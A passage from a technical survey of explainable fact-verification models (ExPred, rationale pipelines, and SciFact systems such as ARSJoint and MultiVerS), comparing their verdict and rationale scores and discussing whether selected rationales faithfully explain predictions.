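Even then, the explanation was rarely necessary for the verdict. When the researchers removed the selected sentence and left the rest of the passage, the model with the faithfulness signal still gave the same verdict for 83.6% of claims, compared with 85.1% without the signal. This is partly because FEVER passages often contain more than one sentence that settles the claim. But the model may also have been judging by the claim alone. When the group gave the plain joint model no passage at test time, its verdict F1 was still 75.6, compared with 89.3 for the full input. With the data consistency signal, the claim-only F1 dropped to 68.2, which the group takes as a sign that the model had come to rely more on the evidence. But claim-only accuracy hardly changed, from 75.7% to 75.6%, so the model could still get about three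 quarters of the verdicts right without reading any evidence.

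## Predicting, explaining, then predicting again: ExPred, 2021

The joint model that Atanasova's group built in 2020 gave its verdict without reading its own explanation. ExPred, which Zhang and colleagues presented in *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, adds a second verdict that depends on the explanation. Its first stage is a joint model that outputs a verdict and a rationale. Its second stage is a separate verdict model that sees the rationale but not the rest of the passage. (A different Zhang led the 2021 work on joint models for scientific claims.)

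Both stages give a verdict on the same claims, so the difference between their scores is roughly the accuracy a verdict model loses when it can read only the explanation. On FEVER, the second stage scored 1.3 points lower than the first.

### Pipelines before ExPred

Strict pipelines of this kind go back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), in which Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola trained two networks together. One selects words from a text, and the other predicts the label from those words alone. The training data contains no human rationales, so the selector learns only from how well the predictor does and from a penalty for long selections.

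Models like this are hard to train. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no step, which blocks the usual gradient-based training, so Lei's group used REINFORCE, a method that tries random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. The two networks also depend on each other, which *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls a "chicken and egg" dilemma, because the selector needs guidance from the predictor, while the predictor can learn only from the words it receives. When DeYoung and colleagues trained this design on FEVER, macro F1 was 0.718 and token F1 was zero. Adding human rationales to training raised token F1 to 0.234 but macro F1 only to 0.719.

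In 2019 Eric Lehman and colleagues built a simpler pipeline for reports of clinical trials. They trained the selector and then the predictor separately, both on human rationales. On FEVER this pipeline scored 0.691 for verdicts and 0.523 for rationales. DeYoung and colleagues then replaced both networks with BERT, and the resulting BERT-to-BERT pipeline scored 0.877 and 0.812.

Zhang and colleagues saw a gap in each approach. Lei's selector originally learned nothing from human rationales. Lehman's was trained without using the verdicts, so its training did not favour the words that the predictor would need. Lehman's predictor also trained on clean human rationales but received the selector's imperfect ones at test time.

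### How ExPred works

ExPred's first stage feeds the claim and the passage into BERT, up to 512 tokens. Two smaller networks share BERT's output. One computes an auxiliary verdict from the vector that represents the whole text. The other goes through the token vectors in order, merges pieces of words back into words, and gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale. ExPred can therefore select any set of words, whereas the 2020 PolitiFact model had to select whole sentences.

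The first stage minimises the sum of a verdict loss and a weighted explanation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{t_i}\,\mathrm{BCE}(p_i, t_i)$$

Here n is the number of words, p_i is the probability the model assigns to word i, and t_i is 1 if an annotator marked the word and 0 otherwise. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability.

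The weights w are there because most words do not belong to the rationale. A FEVER passage averages 327 tokens, and annotators marked about 40 of them. A model that selected nothing would be right about seven words in eight. ExPred therefore weights each word by the inverse of its class's share of the passage, which comes to about 8 for a rationale word and 1.1 for any other word. (The formula in the paper multiplies by the size of the class instead, which would make the imbalance worse, but the text describes the inverse.)

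ExPred then replaces every unselected word with a full stop. If it selected "contained many cities, towns" from the passage about the San Francisco Bay Area, the second stage would receive those words in their original position, with full stops on both sides. The second stage is another BERT model with its own parameters, trained on the first stage's masked passages so that it adapts to that stage's mistakes.

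The group also left a claim out of the second stage's training data if the auxiliary verdict on it was wrong, to keep the second stage from learning from bad rationales. They did not filter the validation or test claims. At test time, ExPred discards the auxiliary verdict and outputs the second stage's verdict.

### Verdicts and rationales on FEVER

Zhang and colleagues tested ExPred on the 6,111 test claims in ERASER's version of FEVER.

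| Model | Verdict component reads | Macro F1 | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-input baseline | Whole passage | 0.916 | None |
| Verdict model trained on human rationales | Human rationale | 0.921 | None |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Selected sentences | 0.877 | 0.812 |
| ExPred without verdict supervision | Selected words | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| ExPred, first stage alone | Whole passage | 0.907 | 0.837 |
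| Full ExPred | Selected words | 0.894 | 0.837 |

Training the first stage on verdicts as well as rationales improved its explanations. When the group trained it on rationales alone, token F1 fell from 0.837 to 0.801, and the second stage's macro F1 fell from 0.894 to 0.795. By F1, ExPred comes close to a human annotator. When DeYoung and colleagues marked rationales in 24 FEVER passages themselves, they agreed with the original annotators at an F1 of 0.871.

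Most of the improvement was in recall. With verdict supervision, ExPred found 90.8% of the words that annotators had marked, up from 81.6%, while its precision fell from 86.8% to 83.4%. (These averages imply a higher F1 than the table gives, probably because the group computed F1 separately for each claim.) The gain in recall probably matters more than the loss of precision. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) altered human rationales and gave them to a BERT model trained on full passages. Removing words from a rationale hurt accuracy much more than adding the same number of irrelevant words. On FEVER, a rationale had to keep more than 90% of its words to be as useful as the full text.

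However, the ten-point gain in macro F1 probably overstates the benefit. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline also lacks verdict supervision, yet it scored 0.877, eight points higher than ExPred without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the two designs are similar, apart from an extra layer in ExPred's explainer and the rationales used to train the second stage. They expected training on human rationales to hurt BERT-to-BERT, but it did much better. ExPred's low score may just reflect a bad training run. Removing the auxiliary verdict must also have removed the filter that depends on it, so the ablation changed two things at once. Full ExPred beats BERT-to-BERT by 1.7 points on verdicts and 2.5 on rationales.

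The second stage scores 1.3 points lower than the first, a difference of about 80 test claims. The group reports one score per model, but Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, trained a full-input BERT on the same data and found a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between seeds, so the gap is probably not due to chance alone. The missing text may not account for all of it, because the second stage also trained on fewer claims and without an explanation loss.

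The first stage scored 0.9 points below the full-input baseline. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does not show the accuracy gain that Atanasova's group reported for joint training on PolitiFact articles.

A rationale can contain enough information for the verdict. The model trained and tested on human rationales scored 0.921, slightly above the full-input baseline, so ExPred's loss seems to come from selecting the wrong words rather than reading fewer. But annotators know the verdict when they choose the evidence, and their choice may reveal it. Carton and colleagues call this label leakage and warn that it can make human rationales look more informative than they are.

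Human rationales can also leave out essential information. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes one that includes an album's release date but not its title. Carton and colleagues give an example from FEVER in which the claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotators left out the sentence that names Legendary's actual parent, the Wanda Group, and a model given their rationale incorrectly classified the claim as supported.

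### Reading comprehension and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues also tested ExPred on two other ERASER datasets, MultiRC and film reviews. In MultiRC, the model reads a passage, a question and a possible answer, and predicts whether the answer is correct. For film reviews, it predicts whether the review is positive or negative. The table gives each model's macro F1, followed by its token F1 if it selects a rationale.

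| Model | MultiRC | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-input baseline | 0.708 | 0.894 |
| ExPred without verdict supervision | 0.725 / 0.609 | 0.814 / 0.142 |
| ExPred, first stage alone | 0.718 / 0.640 | 0.884 / 0.348 |
| Full ExPred | 0.698 / 0.640 | 0.915 / 0.348 |

On MultiRC, verdict supervision brought the rationales closer to the human ones but lowered the final macro F1 from 0.725 to 0.698. The group does not explain this. One possible reason is that MultiRC has the same rationale for a question whether the proposed answer is right or wrong, so the verdict may be of little help in finding it. The drop could also be chance, since Glockner and colleagues found that some of their models varied by more than three points between seeds on this dataset. Either way, the benefit for the final verdict does not hold on all three datasets.

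The best balance between the two losses also differed between datasets. The group tried a range of λ values and kept the one with the best combination of macro F1 and token F1 on validation data, which was 2 for FEVER, 5 for film reviews and 20 for MultiRC. Scores were fairly stable for λ between 1 and 50, but the verdicts quickly got worse above 50.

By a rough calculation, the verdict contributes little to the total loss at that point. If an untrained model gives every word and both verdicts a probability of 0.5, its verdict loss is 0.69 and its weighted explanation loss, before multiplying by λ, is 1.39. The explanation term is then four times as large as the verdict term with λ = 2, and a hundred times as large with λ = 50.

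Zhang and colleagues conclude that pipelines like ExPred perform consistently "at par or even better" than models given the full input. Their results do not support this for FEVER, where ExPred is 2.2 points behind. On MultiRC it is 1.0 point behind, which might count as "at par" given how noisy that dataset is. ExPred is ahead only on film reviews, by 2.1 points, or about four of the 200 test reviews.

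Even that lead is over a weak baseline. Film reviews average 774 tokens and BERT accepts at most 512, so the "full-input" model's input left out the end of many reviews. The same paper quotes a score of 0.970 for a model from ERASER that can read past this limit. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of truncation more directly. Its model's accuracy on film reviews rose from 89.0% to 97.0% when it read six chunks of text instead of one. ExPred has the same 512-token limit as the baseline, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a rationale model can match one that reads the whole review.

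### How far the FEVER result carries

A real fact-checker has to recognise when the evidence neither supports nor refutes a claim. ERASER's version of FEVER, which has only two verdicts, does not test this. Such claims are difficult for a strict pipeline because no words in the passage can show that evidence is missing.

The dataset also supplies a short passage known to contain the answer. ExPred does not search for evidence or deal with sources that contradict each other. And it needs human rationales for training, which few datasets have.

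Zhang and colleagues left human evaluation to future work. Token F1 is weak evidence of whether a reader could follow the explanation or would notice a wrong verdict.

### What a strict pipeline guarantees

A strict pipeline is attractive mainly because the second stage cannot use any word hidden from it, which is why *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) calls such explanations "faithful by construction". DeYoung and colleagues also treat models that select a fixed set of words as inherently faithful, and score them only on agreement with human rationales. They add in a footnote that this assumes the selector and the predictor are independent.

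They use their two faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, only for models that score each word and may still use the whole text. To measure comprehensiveness, they delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the drops in the predicted probability. To measure sufficiency, they keep only those words instead and average the drops in the same way.

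Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on a version of ExPred that ranks words by their rationale probabilities. On FEVER, its comprehensiveness was 0.151 (higher is better) and its sufficiency was 0.068 (lower is better). They compared these scores with those of two of ERASER's methods, one based on attention weights (0.037 and 0.122) and one based on gradients (0.059 and 0.136). They left out a third, LIME, which changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. LIME scored 0.212 and 0.014, better than ExPred on both tests. The comparison is loose because LIME was explaining a different model, but so were the two methods they included.

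### How a selection can carry the verdict

The guarantee does not cover the selector, which could still pass on its own verdict by encoding it in the pattern of selected words. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selections carry such information by training a network to guess a pipeline's verdict from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB film reviews, where random guessing is right 50% of the time, the network guessed the verdicts of Lei's model with 69% accuracy. Nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using this pattern, though the result does not prove that it did.

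ExPred could allow such a code, because its full stops preserve the position of every selected word and the second stage receives that pattern. The filter may make this worse. After filtering, the first stage's verdict is correct for every claim in the second stage's training data, so any trace of that verdict in the selection would be a very reliable clue. Zhang and colleagues did not test for this, but their scores rule out a complete code. If the second stage had recovered the first stage's verdict every time, it would have matched the first stage's score of 0.907, but it scored 0.894.

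A selector can also control the verdict without a code. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* gives the hypothetical example of a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative and passes on the word "disappointed", from which the predictor also predicts "negative". "Disappointed" looks like the reason for the verdict, but the verdict would have been positive if the review had been about Hawaii.

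The same could happen on FEVER with a shortcut such as refuting any claim that contains the word "zero". This risk is real, since a model given the claims without evidence got about three quarters of the verdicts right in a 2021 test by Atanasova's group.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as a hidden "predict-select-predict" chain. In ExPred the chain is explicit, because the first stage trains the same BERT to predict the verdict and select the words. The verdict supervision that improved the rationales therefore also means that the choice of words can carry the first stage's predicted verdict to the second stage.

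Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, construct an extreme case. A black-box classifier reads a whole film review. A selector then picks the first word of the review if the prediction is "positive" and the first two if it is "negative", so a second classifier only has to count words. This system is as accurate as the black box and satisfies the definition of a strict pipeline, but its rationales are useless. This would be easy to disguise by having the selector pick the three most positive or most negative words instead, depending on the prediction, so that the rationale looks sensible.

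Zheng and colleagues also tested two real rationale models on sentences from film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. They then asked graduate students with machine learning knowledge to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

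These results concern models trained without human rationales. ExPred's selector should behave better because it is trained to match annotators' rationales. But a binary verdict is only one bit of information, so a selector could match the human rationale almost exactly and still encode the verdict by adding or omitting a single word.

### Replies to the objection

One way to keep the two parts from learning a shared code is to train them separately. Sarthak Jain and colleagues do this in FRESH, a system presented in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They train an ordinary classifier, use its attention weights or gradients to score the words, keep the highest-scoring ones, and train a new predictor on those. This helps, but the scores still come from a model that has learned to predict the label. In the test with positions alone, the network predicted FRESH's verdicts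 on IMDB with 54% accuracy, much closer to chance than the 69% for Lei's model. On news articles with four possible topics, where a random guess is right 25% of the time, it reached 35%.

ExPred trains its second stage after the first, so the first stage cannot adapt its selections to suit the second. The second stage can still learn to use any clues those selections happen to contain.

Another reply is to check the rationales with a predictor trained independently of the selector. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training a selector and a predictor together can encode the predictions in the selection itself. Its test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor that estimates the label from any subset of the input. Because this predictor was not trained with the selector, it should do badly on selections that rely on such encoding. The paper also introduces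 REAL-X, which trains its selector using a predictor of this kind.

EVAL-X does not catch every explanation that encodes the prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two encoding methods that can get past it on film reviews. One uses words that are statistically associated with the predicted label. The resulting "explanations" were 10 to 100 tokens long, and their EVAL-X scores stayed within 10% of normal. This is hard to prevent, because such words are evidence for the label even if they had nothing to do with the original prediction.

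In 2024 Aahlad Puli, Nhi Nguyen and Rajesh Ranganath proposed a formal definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs reveal. They also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model, so the problem is not limited to models that train a selector and a predictor together.

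The critics disagree about whether the verdict or the rationale should come first. Jacovi and Goldberg would have the model reach its verdict first, using the full text, and then look for words that lead the same model to the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues want the rationale chosen first, but by a selector that people can understand.

### Other rationale models on FEVER

Other groups have built strict models that lose no accuracy on FEVER. The table compares each verdict score, in percent, with a full-input baseline. The scores are macro F1 or accuracy, which are almost the same here because the two verdicts are about equally common. The baseline for BERT-to-BERT comes from Glockner and colleagues.

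| Model | Verdict component reads | Verdict score | Full-input baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-to-BERT pipeline | Selected sentence | 87.7 | 90.2 |
| Full ExPred | Selected words | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| Glockner and colleagues, without human rationales | One sentence | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Glockner and colleagues, with human rationales | One sentence | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Carton and colleagues, strict model | Selected words | 90.7 | 90.2 |
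| Carton and colleagues, best model | Whole passage, selected words tagged | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| FiD-Ex | Whole passage | 92.5 | None |

The model of Glockner and colleagues best addresses the worry about a hidden verdict. It splits the passage into sentences, and BERT processes the claim with each sentence separately, producing a verdict and a confidence score each time. The most confident prediction becomes the final verdict, and its sentence becomes the rationale. No component processes the whole passage, so the choice of sentence cannot carry a verdict that the model reached from other sentences. The model can still exploit patterns in the claim, so the group also included a prediction from the claim alone.

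This works on FEVER because one sentence is enough for almost 99% of the training claims. It failed on film reviews, where the evidence is spread out and often mixed. Without human rationales, macro F1 on the reviews was 53.3, compared with 90.1 for the full-input baseline.

Carton and colleagues' strict model is closer to ExPred, but its selector and predictor train together, so training can use the predictor's errors to correct the selector. ExPred's second stage can't correct the selector this way, which might explain why ExPred loses accuracy and this model doesn't. Joint training also increases the risk that the selector and predictor develop a private code. The model's rationales had a token F1 of 68.4, compared with ExPred's 83.7, so closer agreement with annotators does not guarantee better verdicts.

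The best model of Carton and colleagues scored a statistically significant 1.3 points above its baseline, but it lets the predictor read every word, tagged as important or unimportant, instead of only the important ones. It was also the best of 72 variants.

FiD-Ex has the highest verdict score in the table, but it gives its verdict before its explanation. It uses T5, a text-generating model, to output the verdict and then the numbers of the sentences that support it. Generating numbers instead of copying out the sentences raised token F1 on FEVER from 71.0 to 83.3, with almost no change in accuracy, and it keeps the model from inventing evidence. Lakhotia and colleagues did not compare FiD-Ex with a T5 model that only predicts verdicts, so FiD-Ex's higher score may come from T5 rather than from the order of the outputs.

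The training set-up can matter as much as the design. In *Towards Faithful Explanations*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a joint model of the same general kind as ExPred's first stage, which learns from human rationales and predicts the verdict from the full passage. It scored 83.6 on FEVER, seven points below ExPred's first stage and four below the BERT-to-BERT pipeline. Based on this result alone, the pipeline would seem to be the better design.

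### Rationale models in 2026

Researchers still build models that select first and predict second. *Learn from A Rationalist* tries to make this approach work for small models, which have the most difficulty learning to select and predict at the same time. The small model learns from a larger rationale model's selections and predictions as well as from its own attempts.

Large language models can now supply the rationale labels that ExPred needed from human annotators. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026), three language models label the sentences of a report that support particular features of a case. A smaller model learns to extract such sentences, and a separate classifier makes the prediction. The paper tests this classifier on the extracted sentences alone and with the full report added. This comparison isolates the effect of hiding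 the rest of the text more cleanly than comparing ExPred's two stages does.

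## Joint models and pipelines for scientific claims: the SciFact systems

On FEVER, ExPred received a short passage that already contained the answer. On SciFact, a dataset of biomedical claims, a system must also find the source. This adds a third stage to the pipeline. It also adds an argument for joint training, because an early mistake may do less damage if the stages are trained together. Tests on SciFact support this argument only weakly. The language model and the extra training data made much more difference than the choice between a joint model and a pipeline.

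### The task

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts, in *Fact or Fiction*. Annotators wrote the claims by rephrasing sentences in which one scientific article cites another, without seeing the cited article's abstract. An expert then negated some of the claims to create ones that the abstracts refute. For each claim, a system has to find the relevant abstracts, select the evidence sentences in each, and decide whether the abstract supports or refutes the claim. A third label, "no info", covers abstracts that do neither.

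One claim is that diets low in saturated fat harm infant development. According to the evidence sentence, children in the "intervention group" developed at least as well as the control group. This refutes the claim only if the reader knows from the rest of the abstract that the intervention was a diet low in saturated fat. A strict pipeline would pass the sentence to the next step without that information.

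The two most important scores here are "label only" and "label plus rationale". Under "label only", an abstract is correct if the system found it and gave the right verdict. "Label plus rationale" also requires the selected sentences, at most three, to include a complete set of evidence marked by an annotator. Both are F1 scores over abstracts with evidence, not macro F1 over verdicts, so a retrieval error lowers them even if the verdict component is perfect.

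The test labels are hidden, so many comparisons use the 300 development claims. These claims have only 209 abstracts with evidence, so one more correct abstract raises recall by about half a percentage point.

SciFact verdicts are harder to guess from the claim alone than FEVER's. A claim-only model reached 44.5% accuracy on SciFact, where always answering "supports" would give about 43%.

### Errors in a chain of three stages

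If each of three stages is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right for only 73% of claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). This share can be even lower if a later stage was trained on correct inputs but receives wrong ones. Researchers call this error propagation.

VeriSci, Wadden and colleagues' baseline, is a strict pipeline. It retrieves the three abstracts whose words best match the claim. One RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) then selects evidence sentences, and a second predicts a verdict from the claim and those sentences. On the test claims, VeriSci's F1 for evidence sentences with the correct label was 39.5. Giving it the correct sentences from the abstracts it had retrieved raised this to 63.2, and giving it the correct abstracts as well raised it to 79.9. Wrong verdicts account for the remaining 20 points.

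In *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI*, Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020) kept the three stages but used a three-billion-parameter version of T5 for each. VerT5erini came first in a shared task on SciFact, according to *QMUL-SDS at SCIVER* (2021). On the development claims, its retriever placed 86.1% of the evidence abstracts in the top three. When given the correct abstracts, the other two stages got both the verdict and the evidence right for 75.6% of them. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 65% for the full system, which reached 62%.

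### Joining the last two stages

*A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification* (Li, Burns and Peng, 2020) describes Paragraph-Joint, a model whose selector and verdict component are trained together to try to reduce error propagation. One RoBERTa encoder processes the claim and the whole abstract. The selector scores each sentence, and the verdict component receives the vectors of the selected sentences. The group also built a pipeline version, which makes this one of the closest comparisons available between joint and pipeline designs.

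| F1 on development claims | Pipeline | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved abstracts, label only | 64.0 | 65.1 |
| Retrieved abstracts, label plus rationale | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Retrieved abstracts, sentences with correct label | 52.1 | 55.2 |
| Correct abstracts, label only | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Correct abstracts, label plus rationale | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| Correct abstracts, sentences with correct label | 62.3 | 61.3 |

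The joint model is ahead on four scores and behind on two, and no gap is larger than 3.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that joint training helps when the system must also retrieve abstracts, though they credit this partly to negative sampling, which adds irrelevant abstracts to the training data. Paragraph-Joint retrieves 30 abstracts per claim, and at most about 2% of them can contain evidence, so much of its task is rejecting abstracts.

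Training on FEVER first had a larger effect than joint training. It raised the joint model's label-only score from 59.7 to 65.1 and its label-plus-rationale score from 55.3 to 59.9.

### ARSJoint: three tasks and four losses

Later, *Abstract, Rationale, Stance* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021, a different group from the one behind ExPred) introduced ARSJoint, which brought retrieval into the joint model. Retrieval is only partly joint, because a separate similarity search first narrows the corpus to 30 candidate abstracts per claim. If that search misses an abstract, the joint model cannot select it.

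A single encoder reads the claim, the title and the abstract. One component then decides whether the abstract is relevant, another scores each sentence as evidence, and a third gives the verdict. Each has its own loss, and a fourth term links the first two components:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rat}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{sta}} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}}$$

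The first three losses measure errors in relevance, evidence sentences and verdicts. In the best version of the model, their weights are 0.2, 12.0 and 1.1, and γ is 1.9.

The fourth term aligns attention with evidence. When the first component judges an abstract's relevance, it gives each sentence i an attention weight α_i. The selector gives the same sentence a probability y_i of being evidence. The group expected a good retrieval component to attend to the evidence sentences, so the loss penalises disagreement between the two:

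$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = D(\alpha\,\|\,y) + D(y\,\|\,\alpha), \qquad D(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_i \big[p_i\log q_i + (1-p_i)\log(1-q_i)\big]$$

A sentence with a selector probability of 0.9 adds 0.91 to the penalty when its attention weight is 0.8, and 4.17 when the weight is 0.1. The attention weights can't match the selector's probabilities exactly if an abstract has several evidence sentences, because the weights must add up to 1 and the probabilities don't have to.

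ARSJoint also uses scheduled sampling, which Paragraph-Joint had already applied to this task. Early in training the selector makes many mistakes, and a verdict component that learned from its choices would learn from irrelevant sentences. Training therefore starts with the sentences that annotators marked and gradually switches to the selector's own. In epoch t of T, the probability of using the selector's sentences is

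$$p = \sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)$$

Over five epochs this gives 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1. By the last epoch, the verdict component trains on the kind of input it will receive in use.

ARSJoint trains its parts jointly, but its verdict component receives the claim and the selected sentences. This makes it an explain-then-predict system, unlike the joint model that Atanasova's group trained on PolitiFact articles. The verdict loss can't pass back through the choice of sentences, so it affects the selector only through the shared encoder.

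The design isn't strict, however, because ARSJoint and Paragraph-Joint encode the full abstract before selecting anything, as Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) point out in *MULTIVERS*. The vector for the sentence about the intervention group may therefore already reflect that the children ate a diet low in saturated fat. This can help the verdict, but the verdict component may then use information that a reader of the selected sentence doesn't have. VeriSci and VerT5erini pass only the text of the selected sentences to the verdict component.

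### Where ARSJoint's gain comes from

The table shows F1 on the development claims.

| System | Encoder or model | FEVER training | Label only | Label plus rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriSci pipeline | RoBERTa | Yes | 52.1 | 50.0 |
| VerT5erini pipeline | T5 | No | 66.0 | 62.4 |
| Paragraph-Joint | RoBERTa | No | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| Paragraph-Joint | RoBERTa | Yes | 65.1 | 59.9 |
| ARSJoint | RoBERTa | No | 60.8 | 55.7 |
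| ARSJoint without alignment term | BioBERT | No | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| ARSJoint | BioBERT | No | 66.7 | 62.4 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that learning all three tasks together works better than a full or partial pipeline, but most of the headline gain comes with the change of encoder. With the same encoder and no FEVER data, ARSJoint is only 1.1 points ahead of Paragraph-Joint on label only and 0.4 ahead on label plus rationale. Replacing RoBERTa with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, adds another 5.9 and 6.7 points respectively.

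A pipeline might benefit just as much from a biomedical encoder. When Wadden and colleagues tried different encoders in VeriSci's verdict component, a biomedical version of RoBERTa-base had an accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary version. A fair test of ARSJoint's design would need a pipeline built on BioBERT, which the ARSJoint paper doesn't include.

The evidence for the alignment term is also weak. With RoBERTa, it raised the label-only score by 0.2 points and lowered the label-plus-rationale score by 0.3. With BioBERT, it raised both scores by 2.5 points, but judging by the recall figures, the label-only gain came from getting 125 abstracts right instead of 120. The group also retuned the other loss weights for each version. The weight on the verdict loss was 4.7 without the alignment term and 1.1 with it, so the versions differed in more than the alignment term.

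VerT5erini ties with the best ARSJoint on label plus rationale and is 0.7 points behind on label only. The tie doesn't show which design is better, because VerT5erini is much larger, with 5.6 billion parameters by the count in *MULTIVERS*, compared with 360 million for Paragraph-Joint. ARSJoint's scores are arguably strong for a small joint model, but BioBERT's biomedical training may explain them.

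Differences this small also don't reliably carry over to new claims. Pradeep's group tested VerT5erini with and without a T5 model that reranks the retrieved abstracts. Reranking lowered the label-only score by 0.9 points on the development claims but raised it by 3.0 points on the test claims.

### MultiVerS: a verdict from the whole abstract

MultiVerS, which Wadden and colleagues built in 2021, is joint in a different sense. It processes the claim, title and abstract together with Longformer, an encoder that accepts longer inputs than BERT. One output layer predicts the verdict from a vector that represents the whole input, and another scores each sentence as evidence. If the verdict is "no info", the system outputs no evidence. Otherwise it outputs every sentence with a probability above 0.5, or the highest-scoring sentence if none qualifies.

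The verdict therefore comes first and doesn't depend on the selected sentences. This protects it from selection errors, but the verdict may rest on text that the explanation leaves out.

The design also lets MultiVerS learn from claims that have a verdict but no marked evidence. Before training on SciFact, it trained on FEVER, on claims generated automatically from clinical trial data, and on 58,370 claims generated from the titles of biomedical papers.

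On SciFact's test claims, MultiVerS had a label-only F1 of 72.5, compared with 69.1 for Paragraph-Joint and 68.2 for VerT5erini. These systems differ in many ways, so the group also compared designs that all use Longformer as the encoder. The pipeline uses two separate models, and the verdict model receives only the selected sentences. A third version is trained like MultiVerS but then gives its verdict from the selected sentences alone. The table shows label-only F1 for SciFact and for two datasets of COVID-19 claims, HealthVer and COVIDFact.

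| Dataset and training claims used | MultiVerS | Pipeline | Joint training, pipeline use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact, all | 72.5 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
| HealthVer, all | 77.6 | 78.4 | 70.6 |
| COVIDFact, all | 77.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| SciFact, 45 | 63.3 | 53.0 | 56.2 |
| HealthVer, 45 | 54.7 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| COVIDFact, 45 | 69.7 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| SciFact, none | 46.7 | 22.5 | 28.3 |

When trained on all the training claims, the joint model and the pipeline perform about equally well. MultiVerS, the joint model, leads by 1.6 points on SciFact, and the pipeline is slightly ahead on the other two datasets. The SciFact gap is close to the 1.3 points that ExPred lost on FEVER by predicting from the rationale alone.

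MultiVerS does much better than the pipeline on SciFact when training claims are scarce, partly because the pipeline needs marked evidence even for the automatically generated claims. The researchers marked the sentences most similar to each claim as evidence, but on SciFact the top-ranked sentence is real evidence only 49% of the time. The advantage of MultiVerS therefore comes partly from the training data, not only from reading the whole abstract at test time. It is still useful because expert annotation is expensive.

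The last column of the table also shows that removing text from a trained model's input can be misleading. On SciFact, hiding everything in the abstract except the selected sentences lowered the jointly trained model's score by 12.2 points, but the pipeline, which was trained on selected sentences, scored only 1.6 points below MultiVerS.

To see whether context explains the difference, an annotator examined 128 SciFact test cases. The evidence sentences were enough on their own in 82 cases, but made sense only with the rest of the abstract in the other 46, as in the infant diet example. MultiVerS had an F1 of 84.5 on the first group and 72.7 on the second, and the pipeline had 90.7 and 70.0. The pipeline's score fell further, as Wadden and colleagues stress, but it was also higher on the first group. The recall figures imply that both designs gave the correct verdict for 28 of the 46 context-dependent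 cases, so MultiVerS scored higher on these only because it made fewer false predictions.

The paper attributes the pipeline's correct verdicts in these cases to its training data, which paired incomplete sentences with firm labels and so taught it to give verdicts on insufficient evidence. The pipeline might correctly answer "refutes" to the infant diet claim from a sentence that doesn't identify the intervention, but a reader given the same sentence couldn't check that verdict. The model trained on whole abstracts usually answered "no info" in such cases and got only 6 of the 46 right.

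The encoder and training data again mattered more than the design. Replacing Longformer with RoBERTa in MultiVerS lowered its label-only score on SciFact from 72.5 to 67.6, probably because 27% of SciFact inputs are longer than RoBERTa's limit of 512 tokens. Keeping Longformer but using only FEVER for the initial training lowered the score to 67.9. Either change alone put MultiVerS below both Paragraph-Joint and VerT5erini.

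VerT5erini also predicts verdicts about as well as MultiVerS when retrieval is excluded. On 151 claim-abstract pairs, VerT5erini scored 81.7 for verdicts and MultiVerS 80.9. MultiVerS was better at choosing evidence sentences, scoring 75.0 against 69.8. Agreement between two human annotators was 89.1 on verdicts but only 67.4 on sentences, so even experts often disagree about which sentences count as evidence.

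### Language models on SciFact in 2025 and 2026

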